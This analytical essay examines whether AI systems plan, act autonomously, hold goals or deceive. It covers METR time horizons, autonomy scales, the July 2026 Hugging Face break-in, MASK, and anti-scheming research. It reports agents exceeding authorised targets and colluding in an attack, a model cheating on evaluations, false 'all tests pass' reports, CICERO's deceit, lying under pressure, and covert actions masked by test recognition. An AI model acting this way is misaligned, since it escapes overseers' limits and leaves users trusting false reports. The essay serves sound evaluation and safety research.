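Small error rates also matter more when a solution has many moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will complete the 31 moves for five disks in about 73 per cent of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in only 8 per cent. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. However, it does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, and it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Something else seems to have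 gone wrong too, though nobody has shown exactly what.

The objection to the river-crossing puzzle was stronger. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases. They withdrew them, but pointed out that models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

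When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle, Gemini solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but very little planning, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everybody is over. Gemini had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which allows far less freedom and has no such easy routine. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much planning it takes.

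The Apple critique still holds in part, because reasoning models of early 2025 did break down well inside their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving a model the full algorithm hardly helped, which they consider particularly damaging. This result shows poor follow-through, but it is weak evidence about looking ahead, because a model that has been given the algorithm doesn't need to find it. Lawsen's programs are no better as evidence that models can look ahead, because the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model can write it down from memory. The puzzle was never a good test of looking ahead, since listing every move mainly tests follow-through and writing a program mainly tests recall.

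The breakdown also proved temporary. GPT-5, released later in 2025, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

### Planning without general skill

The planning program Scorpion Maidu cannot write a letter or recognise a cat, yet in 2025 it was better at finding plans than almost every language model. So planning in the classical sense does not require general intelligence. A defender of the one-scale view can fairly answer that somebody must first translate each problem into states and actions, which takes general skill when the situation is unfamiliar. A superintelligence that planned in the open world would have to do this translation itself. Its failures could then come from either the translation or the search, and testers should try to find out which.

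Planning may not be a single ability even within language models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed eleven language models' answers to 1,040 questions. Some questions were about whether an action was possible now or what it would change. Others were about whether a situation could ever arise, or which facts had to become true on the way to the goal. Huang and colleagues compared statistical models with one to four underlying abilities, and preferred a two-ability model in which strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. In this model, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of handling the immediate steps a question involves multiplied by the chance of handling the overall structure. A system with a 90 per cent chance of the first and a 20 per cent chance of the second would answer correctly only 18 per cent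 of the time.

Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better with immediate steps but hardly better with overall structure. This fits the no-scale view, because a single ability should have improved as a whole. The evidence is fairly modest, though. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the share of held-out answers predicted correctly from 84.7 to 86.1 per cent. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so it was probably much smaller than the frontier models that now rival classical planners. These results also don't show whether planning scores rise and fall with scores on other kinds of test.

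### Looking for plans inside a network

A system can reach the same plan by following a recipe or by searching, so its behaviour alone often cannot show which it did. Researchers have therefore looked for plans in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. One method is to train a probe, a small program, to predict the network's later behaviour from its present activations. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The other method, intervention, is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

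Bush and colleagues used both on a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together these predictions mapped the player's future moves. When the researchers made the network stand still for five turns before playing, the map became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

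They then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. When the researchers altered its activations to represent the player as never stepping onto the short route and setting off along the long one, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer altered. Random changes of similar size did this in about 30 per cent of cases. Similar changes to how the network represented the boxes' routes worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

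This is very good evidence that the network forms plans and is guided by them. The evidence that it also evaluates them is weaker, since it consists largely of examples in which the map first showed a blocked route and then a better one. Still, the network meets all three conditions to a reasonable degree, though it had learned only to play Sokoban. Looking ahead, like finding classical plans, evidently doesn't require much general skill.

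Language models are harder to study because they write about everything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in the activations before the second line began, although they had expected to show that the model didn't look for a rhyme until the last word. When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The words in the middle of the line also changed, so the planned ending influenced the words before it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reasonably treats this as a limited form of planning ahead, since it covers a single line.

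Three studies from 2026 looked for this kind of planning in models that anyone can download, and their findings appear to conflict. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed activations at the end of the first line in 23 models and found that both the rhyme and the words before it changed. They call this kind of planning universal, even in models with a billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that models of up to 14 billion parameters seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest models of three families, but found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, that used this information.

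Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as planning. Suppose a model chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, using the last word of the first line. If researchers change its record of that word from "fright" to "pain", the rhyme will change, although the model has planned nothing. Maar and colleagues intervened either at that word or at the line break, whichever worked better. Ma and Rui compared the two places and found that in every model except Gemma-3-27B, only the intervention at the word had much effect. A changed rhyme is therefore poor evidence of planning, and researchers also need to check whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for it.

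To check this, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each second line, hid the first line, and had the model complete what was left. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the lines were leading up to their endings. In a stricter test, Hanna and Ameisen pushed a model towards a new rhyme. The words it wrote changed, but the new words made that rhyme no easier to reach than the old ones had. The evidence suggests that small models prepare slightly for their rhymes but rarely prepare strongly.

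Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a shorter distance. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, but less often when the researchers switched off its representation of "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The mechanism differed from the one for rhymes, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning one kind of task at a time.

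### What would count as more than recall

The plan that a reasoning model writes down is not enough to show that the model planned. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model, trained to play noughts and crosses, that wrote out what each player would do next and then made the best possible move. But it often got the board wrong in the same passage. In one case it counted two noughts and one empty square when there were one nought and six empty squares, so its move can hardly have come from the reasoning it wrote down.

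Activations can also mislead. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a signal about future states has at least three possible sources, and more than one can be present at once. The network may be computing the consequences of its options at that moment, which is the only one of the three that involves looking ahead. It may also have stored the relevant facts during training, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer by itself.

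A reasonable standard would count a system as planning, rather than only recalling, if it solves problems for which it has no ready-made procedure, represents a later step before taking the earlier ones, and changes the earlier steps if the later one becomes impossible or pointless. A system that follows a ready-made procedure will usually fail the last condition, because it carries on as before until it reaches the affected step.

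No study described here tests all three parts in a frontier model. Corrêa and colleagues used hard new tasks but did not look inside the models, and the studies that intervened on activations used a single game, short phrases or couplets. A decisive experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers could take a familiar domain and change one rule so that the usual method fails, for example by letting the table in Blocksworld hold only three blocks. They would then find where the model represents a later move, alter the activations so that the move appears to be forbidden, and see whether the model changes its *first* move accordingly. If it did so across many new rules, a sceptic could attribute little of its success to recall. If the model solved the tasks but its first move never changed, the sceptic would have a much stronger case, though the researchers might also have altered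 the wrong activations.

Outside evaluators usually cannot run this experiment, since companies seldom let them alter the activations of their best models. They can still test models on problems with new rules. A regulator, for example, could write new domains for every round of tests, keep them secret, and require plans close to the shortest possible. Success would show that the model can produce good plans in situations nobody prepared it for, though it would not prove that the model looked ahead in the way Bush and colleagues describe. On the effects view, a test of planning has to show little more than this ability and evidence that the system could carry out the plans.

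## Does independent decision-making mean permission, endurance or goals?

A system that can plan very well may still need a person's approval before it carries out any part of a plan. When people call a system "independent" or "autonomous", they may mean that its operators let it act without approval (permission), that it can finish long tasks without help (endurance), or that it pursues goals that were not in its instructions.

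Three versions of a program that orders stock for a bookshop could differ in permission, endurance and goals. The first buys ten more copies whenever a title runs low, and nobody checks its orders. It has full permission, but each job takes a second and its only goal is the owner's. The second can reorganise the shop's whole catalogue, which would take a librarian a month, but it changes nothing until the owner clicks "approve". It works out the changes without the owner's ideas, so it has endurance without permission. The third needs approval for every order and loses track after a few minutes. However, its training rewarded it for placing orders, and it keeps recommending books the shop doesn't need, although the owner has told it to keep stock low. It has a goal that its instructions did not give it, but neither permission nor endurance.

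The usual argument that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on claims about its goals. Most published scales and tests concern permission or endurance, which are easier to measure.

### Scales of permission

Engineers have graded how much machines are permitted to do on their own for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The framework adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by what is left for the user to do.

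| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential |
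| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capabilities. A highly capable agent that has to consult its user before each action has low autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

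They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which each agent may operate. Their test for this is less convincing than the scale, because it measures something closer to endurance than to permission. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a required success rate. If it fails, the user gives more and more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An incompetent agent that nobody supervises would therefore fall short of level 5, even if its designers had given it complete freedom. A regulator could check permission more directly by finding out which actions the software blocks until a person agrees.

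An agent's autonomy level, even when correctly assigned, is a poor guide to its risk if user approval is a formality. Feng and colleagues give the example of one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a single click from its user to do so. The two are at different levels but pose similar risks.

Some scales combine permission with ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight. A versatile system under close supervision has no obvious place on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid this problem by grading four dimensions separately: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). Each system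 gets a profile instead of a single grade, in keeping with the no-scale view. The bookshop's first program would be high on autonomy and low on everything else. But goal complexity concerns how complicated an agent's goals are, not who chose them. For example, a program that steers a probe to Saturn pursues a very complicated goal chosen entirely by engineers.

### Endurance and the time horizon

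The best-known measure of endurance is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
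3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *b* is the slope of the curve per doubling of length, the predicted chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

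Suppose the horizon is 8 hours and the slope is 0.6. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so 0.6 × log₂(8/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Then log₂(8/t) is about 2.31, and *t* is 8/2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. The same curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of roughly two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them. Still, the example shows that an "eight-hour" system might be reliable enough only for very short tasks if mistakes had serious consequences.

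The horizon measures the difficulty of a job that has to be done as a whole. METR warns that, despite its name, it is not how long an agent can act alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the problems out. The 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

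METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Results were much weaker where success depended on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

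This contrast fits METR's caveats. Unlike most jobs, most of its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who set the task lengths also knew less about the work than an experienced employee would, so an eight-hour task may take such an employee much less time.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for people's failed attempts would instead raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any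 one figure. But a steady trend need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cheating makes endurance even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. It estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of work) if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Evaluators therefore could not measure the model's endurance without first deciding how to count results it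 obtained by means it was not permitted to use.

### When a system has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an undemanding account of what it takes to have goals. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves by working out the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), studying its program (the design stance), or assuming that it wants to win and looking for its best move (the intentional stance). Only the last is practical during a game, and it works very well. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

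This makes goals easy to find. One can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, although this adds hardly anything to knowing how a thermostat works. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if engineers changed the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

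MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows:

1. Researchers pick a candidate goal.
2. They model how a system pursuing that goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible.
3. They find which of these models best predicts the real system's choices.
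4. The score is how much better that model predicts the choices than random guessing does.

Suppose a robot mouse repeatedly chooses among four boxes and can see which one holds the cheese. If it always picks the cheese, the goal "get cheese" predicts every choice and the score is 2 bits per choice, the maximum for four options. If it picks the cheese 70 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other boxes, the score is about 0.64 bits. A mouse that always picks the first box while the cheese moves at random is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because the cheese's location doesn't affect its choices.

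If the cheese were always in the first box, the measure could not distinguish this last mouse from one that wanted cheese. Kenton's method solves this by moving the cheese and seeing what the mouse does. But neither method shows where a goal came from. A mouse whose owner had told it to fetch cheese would get the same score as one that had come to want cheese by some accident of training.

The same limitation applies to tests of language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. Everitt and colleagues infer a model's capabilities from simple subtasks, then compare these with its performance on a larger task that requires several of them at once. If a model's subtask results implied that it could score 90 per cent on the larger task,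 and it scored only 60, it would not be using its full capabilities. Most of the models fell short in this way. Everitt and colleagues point out that this may be desirable, because many ethical principles forbid pursuing an end by every available means. Even a high score would show only that a model made good use of its capabilities on the task it was assigned.

Giving a system a new task can reveal a goal that nobody assigned, but a system with such a goal might also behave well because doing so serves that goal. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that passing behavioural tests is weaker evidence of good aims in more capable systems, and that researchers should also examine a model's internal representations.

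### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Abel and colleagues doubt that there is a single right answer. They argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that an agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings, actions that originate inside that boundary, a goal, and the ability to adapt. An observer has to make choices before judging any of these. For example, a thermostat is an agent if we draw the boundary to include its designers, but not if we draw it around the device alone. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar doubt about goals.

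One reply is that a property can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A train passenger may be moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, yet speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the ground. A law could likewise define "the system" to include a model, its tools and its stored notes, but not the company's engineers. Dennett argued instead that some descriptions capture real patterns, and that anyone who refuses to use them makes worse predictions. Someone who would not treat a chess computer as trying to win could rarely anticipate its moves.

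Abel and colleagues concede that they have neither a formal proof nor a rule for choosing a frame. Their argument causes the most trouble when two frames give about equally good predictions. For example, whether coordinated copies of a model count as one system or several also affects any judgment about their goals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident that Sanders's office cited, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible as set, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

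The agents had no user to consult and many ran for days, so in that respect they had a great deal of freedom. On Feng's scale they were at or near level 5. But their instructions restricted them to one specified weakness in one piece of software, and they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They often knew they were breaking these limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server", and one decided not to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. A scale of user roles would not have revealed the problem, because it measures how closely people supervise an agent and not what they have forbidden.

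The agents could sustain projects largely because there were so many of them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and some 700 joined the attack. Agents that were running out of their allotted budget passed their notes on to others, so projects outlasted the agents that had started them. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached some of the same results alone. A time horizon measured for a single agent would therefore not show what the group could do.

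Whether the agents had goals of their own is much less clear. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack found that 97 were interested in how the exercises were scored, and that this was the main motive for around 60. They wanted to pass OpenAI's test, which suggests that they were pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means. But 21 of the 100 also mentioned helping other agents or the group, and some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. The exercises did not instruct them to do this. However, according to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken each other's requests as instructions.

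Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A reader answered that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task. The reader's explanation accounts well for the interest in scoring but poorly for the sacrifices. An experiment could help decide between rogue agency and effort at the task by giving similar agents an exercise they have already passed, offering them no reward for anything further, and checking whether they still break rules to help the others. Wijk and colleagues had no such evidence. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they had to rely heavily on AI analysts that they describe as often unreliable.

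The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can exceed their permission and cooperate for days, but weak evidence that they have lasting goals of their own. It also shows that agents can be dangerous without such goals. A law covering only systems with goals that nobody gave them might well not have applied to these agents.

OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large and important improvement, but METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and a score of zero cannot rule that out.

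### Intelligence without agency

If permission, endurance and goals can exist separately, it should be possible to build a very intelligent system with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". One part would form theories that explain the available data and estimate how probable each is, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. If someone asked whether a drug would help a patient, the system would give a probability, without trying to bring about the patient's recovery or anything else. It could also supervise ordinary agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

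Such a system would be a more carefully specified version of Bostrom's oracle. It would be a counterexample to the claim that enough intelligence brings independent decision-making. It would also be hard to score on the Legg-Hutter measure, which applies only to things that act.

The main objection to a Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent with a short program. The program would query it for the action most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that action, report the result and repeat the process. Companies would have strong reasons to do this, since customers will usually pay more for a finished job than for advice about it. The aim would come from whoever wrote the program, so the objection does not show that intelligence brings goals. However, a system without goals is safe only while people refrain from supplying them, so a Scientist AI would need strict controls on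 who could use it and what they could connect it to.

Finding good theories may require something like agency. A scientist has to decide which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue, and a system good at such decisions might come to favour whatever makes its predictions easier to fulfil. Bengio and colleagues intend to prevent this by training the system to estimate probabilities accurately and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Their paper is a research plan, so it leaves open whether a system trained this way could keep up with agents that learn by trial and error.

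## Does deception require belief and intent?

People who supervise an agent usually judge its work by its reports, so limits on its permissions protect them only if those reports are true. Suppose a coding agent writes "All tests pass" although 3 of 200 tests failed. The report is false, and a user who relies on it may release broken software. It is less clear whether the agent has deceived the user, because the main definitions of deception differ on whether a deceiver must believe or intend anything.

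### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies if she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending him to believe it. She deceives him if she intentionally causes him to have a false belief that she does not hold. A lie therefore need not be believed, but deception occurs only if the other person has the false belief as a result.

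Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but if John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about the hiding place.

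Someone who passes on a mistake in good faith does neither. So to apply these definitions to the coding agent, we would have to know what it believed about the tests and what it intended the user to think.

### Belief and intention defined through behaviour

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues tried to make the philosophical definition exact without looking inside the agent. They used structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each player can observe, decide and gain. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions as follows:

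- **Belief:** an agent believes a proposition if it behaves as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have behaved differently after observing that it was false.
- **Intention:** roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to follow some other policy (rule of behaviour) were that outcome certain to happen anyway.
- **Deception:** agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

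Their example is a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. T gains by attacking a weak S or by leaving a strong one alone. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

Suppose T attacks only when S retreats. A weak S gets 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so S does best by always defending. T then leaves S alone even when S is weak, as it would if it had seen that S was strong. T would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so it falsely believes that S is strong. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points. A weak S therefore defends to prevent the attack, and the definition correctly counts this as deception.

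The third condition is weaker than it looks, because an agent can meet it by ignoring the truth as well as by knowing it. S defends whether or not it is strong, so by the definition it has no belief about its strength, even though it has observed its type.

### A definition without belief or intention

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) does not require a deceiver to have beliefs or goals. It defines deception as systematically causing others to believe falsehoods, in pursuit of some result other than the truth. The victim must still have beliefs, but the system only needs a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false ones and that we can explain by what the system was optimised for.

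One of Park and colleagues' main examples is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* and tried to make largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, but promised to defend England against any such invasion. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Most people would call this deception under any definition. But Park and colleagues also count as deceptive chatbots that agree with whatever a user thinks, and models that repeat common misconceptions because their training text contained them. A person who sincerely repeats a myth about arthritis is not deceiving anyone, so the definition seems too broad here.

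This definition is also too narrow in one respect. Because it requires a systematic pattern, it may exclude a system that is honest for years and then lies once, when it matters most, which is the case many safety writers fear. A defender could answer that evaluators can run the same model many times in the same situation and count how often it lies. This works if they know which situation to recreate.

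The behavioural definition suits the effects view, because false reports harm the people who act on them, whatever caused the reports. It also suits anyone who holds the no-scale view and doubts that the word "believes" applies to machines.

### One false report under three definitions

The coding agent's report could be false for at least four reasons. The agent may have misread the test log. Its training may have rewarded reports of success, so that it writes them out of habit. It may have treated the job as fiction and played an overconfident programmer. Or it may have known that the tests failed and claimed success to get its work accepted. The table assumes that the user believes the report and acts on it.

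| Why the report is false | Philosophical definition | Formal definition | Behavioural definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread log | No | No | No, unless training favoured such errors |
| Trained to sound successful | No, if it is only a habit | Depends on whether retraining counts | Yes, if it happens regularly |
| Playing a role | No | Probably not | Depends on whether it regularly misleads real users |
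| Wants its work accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it happens regularly |

The definitions disagree most about the agent trained to sound successful. Under the formal definition, an agent intends the user to accept its work only if it would act differently were acceptance certain. A finished model with a fixed habit of reporting success would report it anyway, so it lacks that intention. But if acceptance had been certain throughout training, the model might never have acquired the habit. The model and its training process together can therefore have an intention that the model alone lacks, much as a thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers.

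The user's software is equally broken in all four cases, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem. A model that misreads logs needs to become more accurate, and one that has learned to sound successful needs different rewards. A model that deceives deliberately might respond to either remedy by deceiving more carefully.

### The MASK benchmark

Tests of "truthfulness" usually check whether a model's answers are correct, so a model can raise its score just by learning more facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model holds true:

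1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. Without that pressure, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to.
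4. A program compares the results. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

They tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 per cent of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. These models are now old. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which counts against the idea that models become more honest as they become more capable.

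But part of the fall in honesty could come from how honesty is scored. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie about half of the facts on which they have a belief. If the smaller has beliefs about 60 per cent of the facts and the larger about 90 per cent, they will lie about 30 and 45 per cent of all the facts, although they are equally honest about what they believe. Ren and colleagues also use a rate that avoids this problem by leaving out facts on which a model has no consistent belief.

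MASK tests belief much more directly than it tests intention. Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying that requires an intent to be believed, but they build that intent into the scenarios and do not check for it in each answer. As supporting evidence, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This shows that the model could usually recognise a false statement as false, but it does not establish an intent to be believed, because an actor can also recognise that a line is false.

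In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that the models took these scenarios seriously. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and adrenaline, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking may itself have suggested a test to the model. Still, MASK is better evidence that models will write falsehoods when a situation calls for them than that they try to deceive anyone.

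### Covert actions and models that recognise tests

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, counted models' "covert actions" as a proxy for scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that a system's developers do not want it to have (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers then trained models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, and tested them in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it.

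This is about a thirtyfold reduction, but Smith and colleagues note that the training did not bring the rate to zero. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions rarer and that failing to recognise one made them more common, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models spotting tests. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be well above 0.4 per cent.

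Models that recognise a test may change their behaviour in ways that distort the results in either direction. Recognising the test made models behave better in the covert-action study, but it might make them lie more in MASK if they conclude that the scenario is a story and nobody will be misled.

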